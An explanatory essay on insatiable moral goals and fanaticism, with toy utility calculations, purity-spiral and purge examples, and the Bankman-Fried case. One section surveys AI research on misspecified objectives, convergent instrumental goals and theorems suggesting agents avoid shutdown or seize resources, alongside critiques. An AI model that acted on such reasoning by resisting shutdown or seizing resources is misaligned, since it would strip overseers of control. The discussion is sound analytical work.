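# Insatiable moral goals: why fanatical values push toward ever more extreme action

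## What makes a moral goal insatiable?

A moral goal is insatiable if its holder always sees a further step worth taking. Wanting as much happiness as possible to exist is insatiable, because there could always be more. A satiable goal is one that its holder can meet, or nearly meet, with limited resources, after which further resources add little. Wanting every child in a village to have a measles vaccine is satiable, because the number of children is limited and each needs only a couple of doses. Once they are all vaccinated, the goal is met until more children arrive.

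Most people hold goals of both kinds without serious trouble. The worry about insatiable goals is that no achievement ever gives their holder a reason to stop, which becomes dangerous when nothing else in the holder's outlook restrains them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), by David Althaus and colleagues, including Clare Harris, is a recent statement of this worry. Althaus posted the essay on 12 February 2026 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The essay is mostly about fanatical ideologies, which it counts as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and it discusses insatiable goals in only a few paragraphs.

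### Bounded, unbounded and linear value

Whether a goal can be satisfied depends partly on how much its holder values each additional unit of resources. Value is bounded if no outcome can exceed some fixed amount of it, and unbounded otherwise. Linear value is a kind of unbounded value that grows in proportion to the resources devoted to it, so doubling the resources doubles the value.

The table compares three invented goals. Under each, the first unit of resources is worth 1, and a unit can be anything, such as an acre or a million dollars. The value of r units is 2r/(r + 1) under the bounded goal, the square root of r under the middle one, and r under the linear one.

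| Units of resources | Bounded value (ceiling of 2) | Unbounded value, diminishing returns | Linear value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1.9998 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.999998 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

With 100 units, the holder of the bounded goal already has 99% of the value that goal can provide, and the next 999,900 units add less than 0.02. The holder of the middle goal keeps gaining but needs four times the resources to double the value. For the holder of the linear goal, the millionth unit adds as much value as the first.

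Whether a goal is insatiable depends on both the goal and what else its holder cares about. Even a bounded goal can be insatiable, because the value in the bounded column never reaches 2. A person who also cares about sleep, money and other people will stop somewhere around 100 units, because the remaining 0.02 isn't worth what they would have to give up for it. A person who cares about nothing else has no reason to stop there, since 1.999998 is still more than 1.9998. An unbounded goal with steeply falling returns may be satiable in practice if its holder has other things to spend on.

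### Four ways a goal resists satisfaction

Linear value is the cleanest case of a goal that resists satisfaction, and probably not the most common one in history. There are at least four ways it can happen:

- More is always better. An altruist who wants as many happy lives as possible will always prefer one more.
- No exception is tolerated. An inquisitor who wants a town free of heresy has failed while one heretic lives there.
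- The standard rises with success. A party that has expelled its open opponents starts to count its lukewarm members as opponents.
- The goal is to outdo a rival. Two sects each want to be the more devout, so every new fast by one sets a new target for the other.

The inquisitor has a zero-tolerance goal, meaning one that counts as failed while a single exception remains. In principle the goal is met when there are no heretics left, but it is hard to know when that has happened. Suppose the inquisitor examines a town of 10,000 people and wrongly finds heresy in only one of every hundred innocent people. Even if the town has no heretics, every examination will appear to find about 100. The inquisitor could stop only by accepting some number of apparent heretics as errors, which is incompatible with zero tolerance.

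With a rising standard, there is a definite target at any given moment, but the target keeps moving. Althaus and colleagues discuss the best-known form, the purity spiral, in which members of a movement compete to show their commitment through ever more extreme measures, and give the Reign of Terror in revolutionary France and Mao's Cultural Revolution as examples. Such a spiral could keep widening the definition of "enemy" so that there is always someone left to punish. A member who proposed only execution where others wanted eternal torture might look like a traitor. They call this speculative for the far future, where the movement has already won and has no real enemies left.

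A purity spiral combines a rising standard with rivalry, because the standard rises as each member tries to get ahead of the others. Either can occur without the other. A monk alone in a cell may find each degree of holiness inadequate once he reaches it, even with nobody to compete against. Two empires may race to have the larger fleet without ever changing their idea of what a fleet is for. In a rivalry, unlike the other cases, one side can be fully satisfied if the other gives up, but both sides can't be satisfied at once, whatever resources they have.

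Some moral goals are hard to satisfy, or hard to bargain over, without being insatiable. A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money, comfort or other ordinary goods. A family that won't sell its burial plot at any price holds a sacred value, but is content as long as it keeps the plot. Althaus, replying to a reader's comment, contrasts two people who value untouched nature. Someone with a vague preference for it would presumably let others reduce wild animal suffering there in exchange for enough resources, while an "ecological fanatic" would refuse every offer. The two may want the same amount of untouched nature but differ in what they will trade.

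A fussy value counts only a narrow range of possible worlds as close to the best. Althaus and colleagues think fanatics often have values like this, and mention religious fundamentalists who object to music, most books and most clothes. One strict study group in Saudi Arabia in the early 1990s forbade its members to watch *The Smurfs*, which it believed was a Western plot. A fussy goal is hard to achieve, but someone who achieves it may well stop there. It becomes a much bigger problem for everyone else when it is also linear, because the holder then wants the narrow range to prevail everywhere and counts each acre where people watch cartoons as a loss.

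### What counts as a fanatical value system

A fanatical value system is a set of moral beliefs that is held with absolute certainty, divides people into good and evil, and permits any means of achieving its goals. Althaus and colleagues call these three features the "fanatical triad" and derive them from older academic work on dogmatism, tribalism and totalitarianism.

Certainty here means that the fanatic follows an authority he believes cannot be wrong, whether a holy book, a leader or a party, and treats doubt itself as wicked. Rudolf Hess declared that Hitler was always right, and the Khmer Rouge had a slogan to the effect that their organisation could not make mistakes. The fanatic also divides the world into good and evil, setting a sacred "us" against an enemy beyond redemption. That enemy can be a very large group. ISIS, for example, killed other Muslims for insufficient piety. In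 choosing means, the fanatic drops the usual restraints on violence, such as empathy and the rule of law, and sometimes reverses them so that mercy counts as a weakness.

All three come in degrees, and a person can have a lot of one and little of another. The authors imagine a "Bayesian Nazi" who holds Nazi views as probabilities, updates them on evidence, and so might still be talked out of them. Someone with certainty and a taste for drastic measures but no hatred lacks a motive for mass harm, while someone who hates but is unwilling to use violence doesn't act on that hatred. Movements also include both true believers and people who conform out of fear or to advance their careers. The authors prefer "fanaticism" to "extremism" because "extremism" usually describes groups at the edge of society, and they are at least as worried about fanatics who run the state.

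Strong moral conviction is not the same as fanaticism. Their example is Martin Luther King Jr., who held radical views for the time but stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence, and so has none of the three marks. The distinction is not entirely clean, though, because they also say that the danger of fanatics arguably comes from moral convictions that are too strong. They cite a 2005 study by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues in which stronger conviction led to less tolerance and less cooperation. Strong conviction is probably one ingredient of fanaticism, but King had other commitments that kept his in check.

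Philosophers also use "fanaticism" in a technical sense that has nothing to do with hatred. Expected-value fanaticism means preferring a tiny chance of enormous value to a certain modest good. The EA Forum's *Fanaticism* entry treats it as an apparent problem for any moral theory that ranks options this way. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one option saves 1,000 people for certain, while another has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10 trillion people over the whole future. If value is linear in lives, the second option has an expected value of 10,000 lives, so it ranks above the first.

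Someone with the bounded goal in the table above values no outcome at more than 2, so a one-in-a-billion chance of any outcome is worth at most two billionths to them, far less than a certain value of 1. For someone with an unbounded goal who ranks options by expected value, a large enough prize always makes up for poor odds, even with diminishing returns. A person can reason this way while being very unsure about ethics, having no enemies and wishing nobody harm. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended this position in an academic journal in 2022.

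### The argument about extreme optimisation

Extreme optimisation means pushing the world as far as possible toward one goal, while giving little or no weight to anything else. Althaus and colleagues argue in four steps that fanaticism may lead to it.

Ordinary people tend to be satisficers, who stop at an outcome that is good enough, rather than maximisers, who seek the best one available. Someone who takes the first dry, affordable flat they find near work is satisficing. Most people treat their moral and political aims in much the same way. They compromise, do what is convenient and are happy to trade.

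According to this argument, fanatics are more likely to maximise what they value, and to do so by any means necessary. In the extreme case, they would want every atom in the universe arranged to suit their ideology, which would leave no room for what anyone else values.

Moral desires in general seem to need more resources than selfish ones, a claim the authors take from a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman. Most people would presumably be happy with a galaxy or two if they considered only their own comfort, and some frugal ones could manage with a single solar system. But a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, would see leaving the rest empty as an enormous waste. How well the evidence supports this claim is a separate question. The authors add that caring about scale is not a fault in itself and is arguably part of taking morality seriously.

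Finally, on this account, fanatics have plenty of moral conviction but lack humility, moderation, concern for the well-being of people who disagree with them, and side constraints. A side constraint is a limit on what someone may do in pursuit of a goal, however much breaking it would advance the goal. For example, the staff of a vaccine charity observe a side constraint if they refuse to steal, even to buy more vaccine. The conclusion is that without such limits, perhaps no victory is total enough and no punishment severe enough to satisfy a fanatic.

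The steps depend on each other more than their order suggests. The claim about resources applies to utilitarians and other mild people as much as to fanatics, so it can't by itself show that fanatics are dangerous. A maximiser whose only moral desire is to restore the village church will stop once it is restored. An altruist with an enormous goal and firm side constraints will send a lot of money abroad and press friends to do the same. Someone with no side constraints who is content with good enough may do terrible things but will then stop. The frightening case is a person who maximises, has an enormous goal and accepts no side constraints.

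The weakest step is the claim that fanatics maximise. The essay presents this as likely and offers little direct evidence for it in that passage. Some support comes from a footnote elsewhere in the essay, which describes fanatics as, in a narrow sense, more consistent than other people. Ordinary people keep their beliefs in separate compartments and are often too lazy to follow an idea to its end. Fanatics override this inconsistency, which otherwise protects everyone from bad ideas.

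But the essay also describes fanatical leaders who compartmentalised very well when power was at stake, and Stalin and Hitler cooperated for almost two years. Such leaders may have been maximising patiently, or fanatics may settle for less more often than their speeches suggest. Sacred values, which the essay describes as close to a defining feature of fanaticism, raise another difficulty. A person who will never give up one particular shrine is following a rule rather than trying to get as much as possible of something.

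Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, wrote in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that fanaticism never sleeps and is "never glutted". Conscience does not stop it, he wrote, because it has "pressed conscience into service". In his view, greed, lust and vengeance can be restrained by motives such as piety, benevolence or honour, but nothing restrains fanaticism.

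Bentham makes two points here. "Never glutted" means that the fanatic can never be satisfied, whereas a greedy man can in principle have his fill. The second point is that conscience doesn't restrain the fanatic. A thief may feel guilty and stop, but a persecutor who feels guilty is likely to feel it about the heretics who got away. These points correspond fairly well to the last two steps of the modern argument, the desire for resources and the lack of limits. Bentham treats the two as one condition, as the modern argument does.

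### Insatiable without being fanatical, and the reverse

Insatiability and fanaticism are separate properties, though, because none of the three marks of a fanatical value system concerns how much its holder wants.

Brian Tomasik is a writer known for negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters more than anything else. This goal is about as insatiable as a goal can be, because there is more to do as long as anything suffers anywhere. Yet Althaus and colleagues cite Tomasik as an example of a very kind person who would be highly unlikely to want a violent coup and badly equipped to carry one out. They also note how much weight Tomasik puts on cooperation and compromise. Gentle altruists like this may be exhausted, or poor from giving money away, but they pose little danger to others.

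A sect can have all three marks and still have a limited goal. Its members might be certain that a particular hill belongs to them, regard the people living there as servants of the devil, and be ready to kill all of them to get it. That would be a catastrophe for those people. But the sect wants only that hill, and once its members have it they will build a temple and stay at home, so they are no great threat to people in the next valley.

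It is hard to say how common such modest fanatics are. The aims that Althaus and colleagues list are all vast: Hitler's thousand-year Reich, a global caliphate, world revolution. But these are the aims of famous fanatics, and having vast aims is one way a fanatic becomes famous. A list drawn from history books will therefore tend to make fanaticism and vast aims look more closely linked than they are.

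Insatiable ambition need not be moral. One reader of the essay objected that the Mongols under Genghis Khan just wanted an empire and did not think their enemies evil. The authors cited scholarship suggesting that Genghis came to believe Heaven had destined him to rule the world, so that anyone who denied his right to do so became an enemy. The reader found this weak because the early Mongol Empire was so tolerant of other religions. The authors think the distinction matters either way, because a conqueror who only wants an empire would at least in principle be open to a deal, while a fanatic may see the offer as an insult to the cause.

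## Why does a goal with no stopping point lead to extreme action?

Whether an endless goal leads to extreme action depends mostly on what happens to the other things its holder cares about. Many people have a goal they will never finish and still take time off. A few invented cases with simple numbers help show which features of a goal lead to extremes.

### How a moral goal absorbs a budget

Take an altruist who divides a budget between ordinary goods, such as food, rest and time with friends, and the moral goal of creating more happy lives. The philosopher MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays that Fin Moorhouse co-wrote in part, represents preferences of this kind with a quasilinear utility function:

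U(x, y) = f(x) + y

The altruist spends x on ordinary goods and y on the moral goal. The value of the ordinary goods, f(x), rises more and more slowly as x grows, because a tenth pair of shoes adds less than the first. The value of y is linear, so each extra unit spent on the moral goal adds as much as the one before.

Suppose f(x), the value of spending x units on ordinary goods, is 10 ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. The next unit spent on ordinary goods is then worth 10/x, while the next unit spent on the moral goal is always worth 1. Spending on ordinary goods adds more value until x reaches 10, so the altruist spends the first 10 units on them and everything else on the goal. The goal gets 90% of a budget of 100 and 99.999% of a budget of a million.

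The table gives the share that goes to the moral goal under this function and two others.

| Budget | 10 ln x + y | 10 ln x + 2√y | 10 ln x + 90 ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 8% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 38% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99% | 90% |

The middle column shows that the goal can be nonlinear, as long as it loses its appeal more slowly than ordinary goods do. The altruist can also care about it only a little. If each unit of y counted for only 0.01, the switch would come at 1,000 units instead of 10, and someone with a million units would still give away 99.9%. MacAskill concludes more generally that, with a large enough budget, even a weak preference for promoting the good would make someone want to spend almost everything on it.

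In the last column the moral goal is also insatiable, since its value has no ceiling and more is always better. But its returns diminish at the same rate as those of ordinary goods, so the split stays at 10% for ordinary life and 90% for the moral goal however large the budget grows. With a budget of 100, this person behaves exactly like the linear altruist. With a million, this person keeps 100,000 for ordinary life, while the linear altruist keeps only 10. A movement's behavior while it is poor may therefore be a bad guide to what it will do with much more money.

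Giving away 99.999% of one's own money is extreme, but it doesn't hurt anyone else. The danger is in how people get more. Suppose the linear altruist and the other person could each seize another 1,000 units from a neighbour, and each counts the risk, effort and guilt as a loss of 5. The linear altruist values the extra units at 1,000 at any budget above 10, so they are worth stealing however rich the altruist becomes. The other person values them at about 240 at a budget of 100, but at only 0.1 at a budget of a million, which is too little to justify stealing them.

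If ordinary goods count for nothing, f disappears and U is simply y. For someone with a million units, this frees only the last 10 for the moral goal, but with f, giving up those 10 would be a large loss. Cutting x from 10 to 1 lowers U as much as losing 23 units of the moral goal, and cutting it from 1 to 0.001 lowers U by another 69. Since 10 ln x falls without limit as x approaches zero, no gain to the goal would justify giving up the last of x, whereas without f any gain would.

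The altruist's willingness to harm others therefore depends heavily on whose goods x includes. If the altruist's ordinary concerns include the neighbours' safety, the altruist will be as reluctant to sacrifice it as to give up their own food. Someone who has stopped caring about the neighbours, or has come to see them as servants of evil, no longer counts their safety in x and will sacrifice them for a very small gain toward the goal.

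Real people may not fit the formula. MacAskill notes that selfish desires can be linear too, such as wanting twice as many years of bliss, or more and more shrines to one's own image. Billionaires, who should be well past the point where ordinary goods stop mattering, give away only around 6% of what their wealth earns.

### Hunting the last enemy

A zero-tolerance goal can be reached, but its holders can't tell whether they have reached it. Suppose a party thinks there is a 50% chance that one traitor remains in a town, and each purge halves that chance. The party values a town free of traitors at 1,000, and counts the money and disruption of each purge as a loss of 10.

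The first purge cuts the chance from 50% to 25%, which is worth 250. The next four are worth 125, 62.5, 31.25 and about 15.6. A sixth would be worth about 7.8, which is less than it costs. Someone who weighs costs stops after five purges and accepts the remaining chance of about 1.6%.

Now suppose the leader gives the goal absolute priority, so that any reduction in the chance of a traitor outweighs any loss. The sixth purge reduces the chance a little, so the leader orders it, then orders the seventh for the same reason. After 20 purges the chance is about one in two million. After 100, the party's losses total 1,000, which is as much as success was worth to the person who weighed the losses, and the leader still considers the next purge justified.

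A goal has no stopping point when it takes absolute priority, so that the person pursuing it refuses to count costs at all. Someone who cared a great deal about the goal but still weighed costs would stop. If a town without traitors were worth a million to them, they would stop after 15 purges, and if it were worth a billion, after 25. Making the prize a thousand times larger adds only ten purges because the chance that a traitor remains shrinks so quickly.

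The calculation so far leaves out mistakes. If the town is like the inquisitor's, with 10,000 innocent people and a 1% error rate, the first purge condemns about 100 of them. With fresh errors each time, five purges condemn about 490, twenty condemn about 1,820, and 69 condemn about half the innocent population. Later purges also condemn more innocent people for each traitor caught. The first condemns about 100 for a 25% chance of catching the traitor, which averages 400 per traitor caught. The sixth condemns about 95 for a 0.8% chance, or roughly 12,000 per traitor caught.

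Even a little concern for the innocent changes the result. If the person who weighs harms counts each wrongful condemnation as a loss of 1, a thousandth of the value of success, they stop after two purges. At a loss of 3 each, the first purge isn't worth doing. The leader who gives the goal absolute priority may sincerely regret every one of these deaths too, but the regret doesn't affect the decision.

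These numbers depend on assumptions that could be wrong in either direction. If the same 100 odd-looking people fail the test every time, the death toll stops at 100. If the sons of the condemned become traitors, the chance of a traitor may not fall at all, which would strengthen the case for stopping early but also give the leader more traitors to look for. Few people probably give any goal absolute priority, but a party could act as if it did, because the first member to propose stopping might be the next suspect.

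### What the target leaves out

Both examples assume that people pursue exactly what they value, but people usually pursue something they can count. An inquisitor who wants sincere belief can't observe it, so he may count confessions instead. Confessions might be a fair sign of heresy while nobody is trying to produce them. But once inquisitors get credit for each one, they can use torture to get more, and a confession then reveals very little about what anyone believes. This is an example of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

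*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out what happens to the goods that a target omits. In the paper, a person gives instructions to a robot, but the reasoning applies to any agent that follows an incomplete target. The person cares about several goods, and the target mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one good means less of another. Each good also has a floor below which it can't fall.

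Their first theorem is that if the agent's optimisation settles down, every omitted good ends up at its floor. If some omitted good were still above its floor, the agent could take a little of it, turn the freed resources into a good that the target mentions, and score higher, so its optimisation would not have settled. The argument requires only that the omitted good uses something the agent can put to other use, not that the agent dislikes the good.

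Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, since those are easier to measure.

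As resources shift, the system passes through a point where all four goods stand at 5. The total has risen to 20, the best possible, and the measured part has risen from 2 to 10. Anyone who checked the results at this point would have concluded that the target was excellent. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two goods are at zero. The measured part is then at its highest value, 14.1. The total is also 14.1, which is lower than it was at the start.

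Reducing an omitted good to its minimum is not always a disaster, because the minimum may be acceptable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted good must be able to fall far enough. Then, for every incomplete target, the agent eventually makes the world worse than any level of misery we specify. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns to each good are enough to meet the first condition, given some technical assumptions. Ordinary human values do tend to show diminishing returns. People want some of many things, so a world with an enormous amount of two things and none of the rest is bad for them.

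This can apply to a moral movement in two ways. The founders may have cared about many things but written down only a few, so their followers can ruin what the founders wanted while doing everything they asked. Or the fanatic may care about nothing outside the creed. The omitted goods then matter only to other people, and the fanatic sees no error to correct. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but pointing out the damage could help only in the first.

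Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much an agent would have to know about someone's values to pursue them safely at full strength. They compare a robot with random controls, which falls over and lies on the floor, with a highly capable robot that has a random goal. The capable robot rearranges the world to suit its goal, which is likely to be far worse for everyone else. Because the damage comes from competence, incompetent fanatics should worry people less than able ones.

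Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the true values the agent's goal must contain. The minimum is the product of two factors. One grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer, and the other grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about, since the agent then needs a longer list of acceptable alternatives. In their simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the agent must reach a safe one at least half the time, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, roughly the text of a short novel, which a person could write down. They think realistic cases require far more information, and suggest terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes.

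The theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which Marklund and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Someone who learns that it is wrong to burn the baker can reasonably infer that it is wrong to burn the candlemaker. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement stays very large, but they leave most forms of generalisation to future work. The size of the requirement is therefore doubtful, but the qualitative claim that harder optimisation needs a more accurate goal holds up better.

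They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little the agent can know about the true values, there is some goal that, when optimised to some limited degree, does better than acting in ignorance. A rough moral goal can therefore be worth pursuing up to a point, which is part of the case for satisficing.

### Moral views that agree early and part later

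People with very different ethics agree about a lot today, including the value of health, wealth and freedom. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the essay in MacAskill's series that contains the quasilinear function, argues that much of this agreement won't last as people gain more power to get exactly what they want.

People with different moral views initially favor many of the same actions because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist thinks a life goes well when it contains pleasure, while someone who holds a preference-satisfaction view thinks it goes well when the person gets what they want. Both would cure malaria first, because sick people have less pleasure and fewer satisfied wishes. Once improvements like these run out, the hedonist might try to engineer a uniform state of bliss in which nobody has many wishes at all. The person who values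 satisfied preferences would consider that a loss.

This is much the same process as in the website example, because each view is an incomplete measure of the other. Pursuing pleasure moderately also satisfies many preferences, but pursuing it to the extreme takes resources, and eventually minds, away from satisfying them.

The essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk 10 metres can't end up more than 20 metres apart. If they each walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them a long way apart. Even if both wander at random, their expected distance apart grows with the square root of the time, so wandering for a hundred times as long leaves them about ten times as far apart.

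Some present moral agreement may also result from pressure. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which ended polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a divine revelation after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People who need neighbours, customers and allies have good reasons to keep their moral views within the usual range. A movement that has won total power no longer has those reasons, and it has the means to act on views that others don't share.

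But people who argue with each other can also move closer together. If most moral disagreement came from mistakes about facts or logic, more reflection would reduce it. The walking comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers towards the same place, which is the point in dispute. The claim about power doesn't depend on this assumption, because two people whose views never change can still favour increasingly different worlds as they gain the ability to build them.

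### From "more is better" to "seize everything"

Someone with an insatiable goal may not try to take everything. Most of the formal work on whether such a goal leads to this behaviour is about artificial agents, perhaps because a modeller can simply stipulate that they have a single goal.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, imagine a universe divided into regions. An agent values the state of each region, adds up the values and chooses the plan with the highest total. It can take resources from one region and spend them in another. Suppose one region is a valley, where the agent can do something that returns all the resources it uses and yields some extra. If the agent doesn't care about the valley, taking the extra never makes its plan worse. If the extra would also let it do better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources, every best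 plan takes something from the valley.

The agent's concern for the valley protects it only up to a point. Suppose the difference between the best and worst possible states of the valley is worth 50 to the agent. If the valley's resources would add more than 50 elsewhere, every best plan takes some of them. The value of the resources elsewhere grows linearly with their quantity, so if the valley is rich enough, that value will exceed any fixed limit on the agent's concern for the valley.

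The authors illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent likes bits set to 1, can burn any bit for energy, and can spend energy to turn a 0 into a 1. In a region it doesn't care about, it burns almost everything. In a region it does care about, it turns bits to 1 and burns the rest. It interferes in both cases, which harms any inhabitants who want to keep their 0s. The agent will trade with them only as long as it gains more from trade than from force.

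In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher Thorstad objects that arguments like this conflate three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. An agent with several values may want more of something and still refuse to sacrifice its other values to get it.

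Thorstad raises five problems for the theorems:

- They often prove something other than the third claim, for example that agents tend to keep their options open.
- They treat the agent as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to think about reasons against doing so.
- They assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent.
- Some of the threats have easy fixes.
- The agents lack moral understanding or moral motivation.

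Several of these apply directly to the universe of regions. The agent strips the valley because the modeller gave it a low weight. If a designer gave it a high weight instead, resources would flow into it from elsewhere. A designer could also cap the value of the other regions or forbid certain acts. Thorstad agrees that an agent who cares nothing for people will treat them badly but finds this unsurprising, and compares it to grinding coffee beans every morning with little care for their welfare.

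In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published a later theorem that relies on counting. In a simplified version, an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If the rewards are shuffled among the states at random, then nine times out of ten the best state is one where the agent stays on. So for most possible goals, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad replies with an example called Dreamland, a large set of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If we replace the off state with 100 states in which the agent counts sheep, then by the same counting about 92% of shuffles favour Dreamland. Either agents would go there, which makes them easy to contain, or counting states is a poor way to predict what they will do. There are also far more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but that doesn't make a decent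 person likely to harm her.

These are good objections to the claim that almost any capable agent will seize power, but they are weaker against the same claim about human fanatics with insatiable goals. Nobody designs a fanatic, so nobody can set a higher weight on the valley. Thorstad's suggested fixes, such as limits on value and forbidden acts, are much the same restraints that fanatics lack. Fanatics have plenty of moral motivation, but on Bentham's account it already serves the cause, so more of it wouldn't hold them back.

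A person who is clever about means and foolish about ends is also less strange than Thorstad's second objection suggests. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments about catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) discuss the related idea that a truly intelligent agent would examine its goals and drop the monstrous ones. They answer that people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. They also recommend studying the particular goals agents are likely to have rather than goals in general. This is often possible with a fanatical movement, because it publishes its goals.

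Thorstad's first objection also applies to human beings. If more is always better, it follows only that more resources would be useful. Someone with such a goal has reason to seize everything only if they also give little or no weight to the people who would lose, and expect to gain from the seizure. Often it isn't worth the risk. If a coup has a 30% chance of doubling a movement's resources and otherwise loses them all, the expected result is 60% of what the movement already has, so even someone who values every additional unit of resources equally would not attempt it. Such a person would gamble at better odds, but an insatiable goal alone is as much a reason to avoid waste as to take risks.

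Forethought rejects another argument for the same conclusion, which starts from the divergence of moral views. If other people's values will end up far from mine, and only a narrow range of futures is any good, perhaps I should get as much power as I can. Forethought responds with a rough calculation. Suppose someone has a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth with that person in charge of everything. Increasing their power a hundredfold over a lifetime would raise the future's value to a millionth. If there is a reasonable chance that people's values would converge under good conditions, helping humanity survive and reach those conditions could raise it more.

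According to a footnote in the essay, the argument fails for anyone who is already extremely powerful. A ruler who controls a tenth of the world and could double that share stands to gain about a tenth of the world, not a millionth. A ruler who believes the enemy is beyond redemption has already rejected the hope of convergence that the argument relies on.

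## Why would someone stake everything on a moral goal?

Someone with linear value would refuse a coup that had a 30% chance of doubling a movement's resources and otherwise lost them all, but would accept one with a 51% chance. Most people would turn down both bets if their own savings were at stake, because a second house is worth less to them than the first. With linear value, doubling a fortune is as good as losing it is bad, so only the average outcome matters. Economists call this attitude risk neutrality.

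The table covers the three goals from the earlier comparison of bounded, unbounded and linear value. For each, it shows the lowest chance of winning at which someone who ranks options by expected value would stake everything on a double-or-nothing bet.

| Units already held | Bounded value (ceiling of 2) | Unbounded value, diminishing returns | Linear value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 70.7% | 50% |
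| 100 | 99.5% | 70.7% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 70.7% | 50% |

Someone with a bounded goal grows more careful as their fortune grows, while someone with a linear goal never does. A leader with a linear goal therefore also has less reason to prefer a settlement to a war.

### Double or nothing

Suppose the linear gambler can repeat the 51% bet. Each round multiplies the expected stake by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02, so after ten rounds the expected value is about 1.22 times the original stake. But the chance of winning all ten rounds, and so holding 1,024 times the original stake, is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about one in 840. Otherwise the gambler has nothing. After 100 rounds the expected value is about 7.2 times the original stake, and the chance of having anything left is about 6 in 10^30.

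There is no good place to stop, because each extra round raises the expected value. Yet a gambler who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually. A more cautious player could stake only 2% of the fortune each round, which gives the fastest long-run growth at these odds. The linear gambler rejects this plan because it raises the expected fortune by only 0.04% a round, compared with 2% for staking everything.

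Diminishing returns don't necessarily prevent this. Someone who values r units at the square root of r refuses a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the stake and a 49% chance of losing everything, but accepts one with a 51% chance of quadrupling it, since 0.51 × √4 is also 1.02. If bets this generous keep coming, this person also keeps accepting them until everything is lost.

### The case of Sam Bankman-Fried

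Sam Bankman-Fried, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, defended this kind of reasoning in public. He called himself a utilitarian and said he had gone into business to give the money away. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), he said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. The economist Tyler Cowen then asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of everything disappearing. Bankman-Fried accepted the hypothetical after adding the assumption that the two Earths couldn't interact, since otherwise people from one might have settled the other anyway. When Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing, he replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

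He applied the same reasoning to charity in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. He argued that doing good has no diminishing returns because "more good is more good". He thought money might eventually have diminishing returns, but that a donor could spend at least $100 billion before running out of good uses, since fighting a single tropical disease could absorb a billion dollars a year. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that betting $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion would be madness for a private person but not so crazy for an altruist. Bankman-Fried completely agreed. His trading firm, Alameda Research, was already doing well when he started FTX, which he gave only a 20% chance of any success.

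This argument has a gap even for a sincere altruist, because returns are roughly linear only for a donor who supplies a small part of a cause's money. Bankman-Fried was by then the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruism projects. If he lost everything, those projects would have to cut some of their most valuable spending as well as their least valuable, so he had more reason for caution than a small donor.

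Alameda spent billions of dollars that customers had deposited with FTX. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money, which exposed a shortfall of about $8 billion, and FTX went bankrupt. A year later, a Manhattan jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. The court put the losses at more than $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*.

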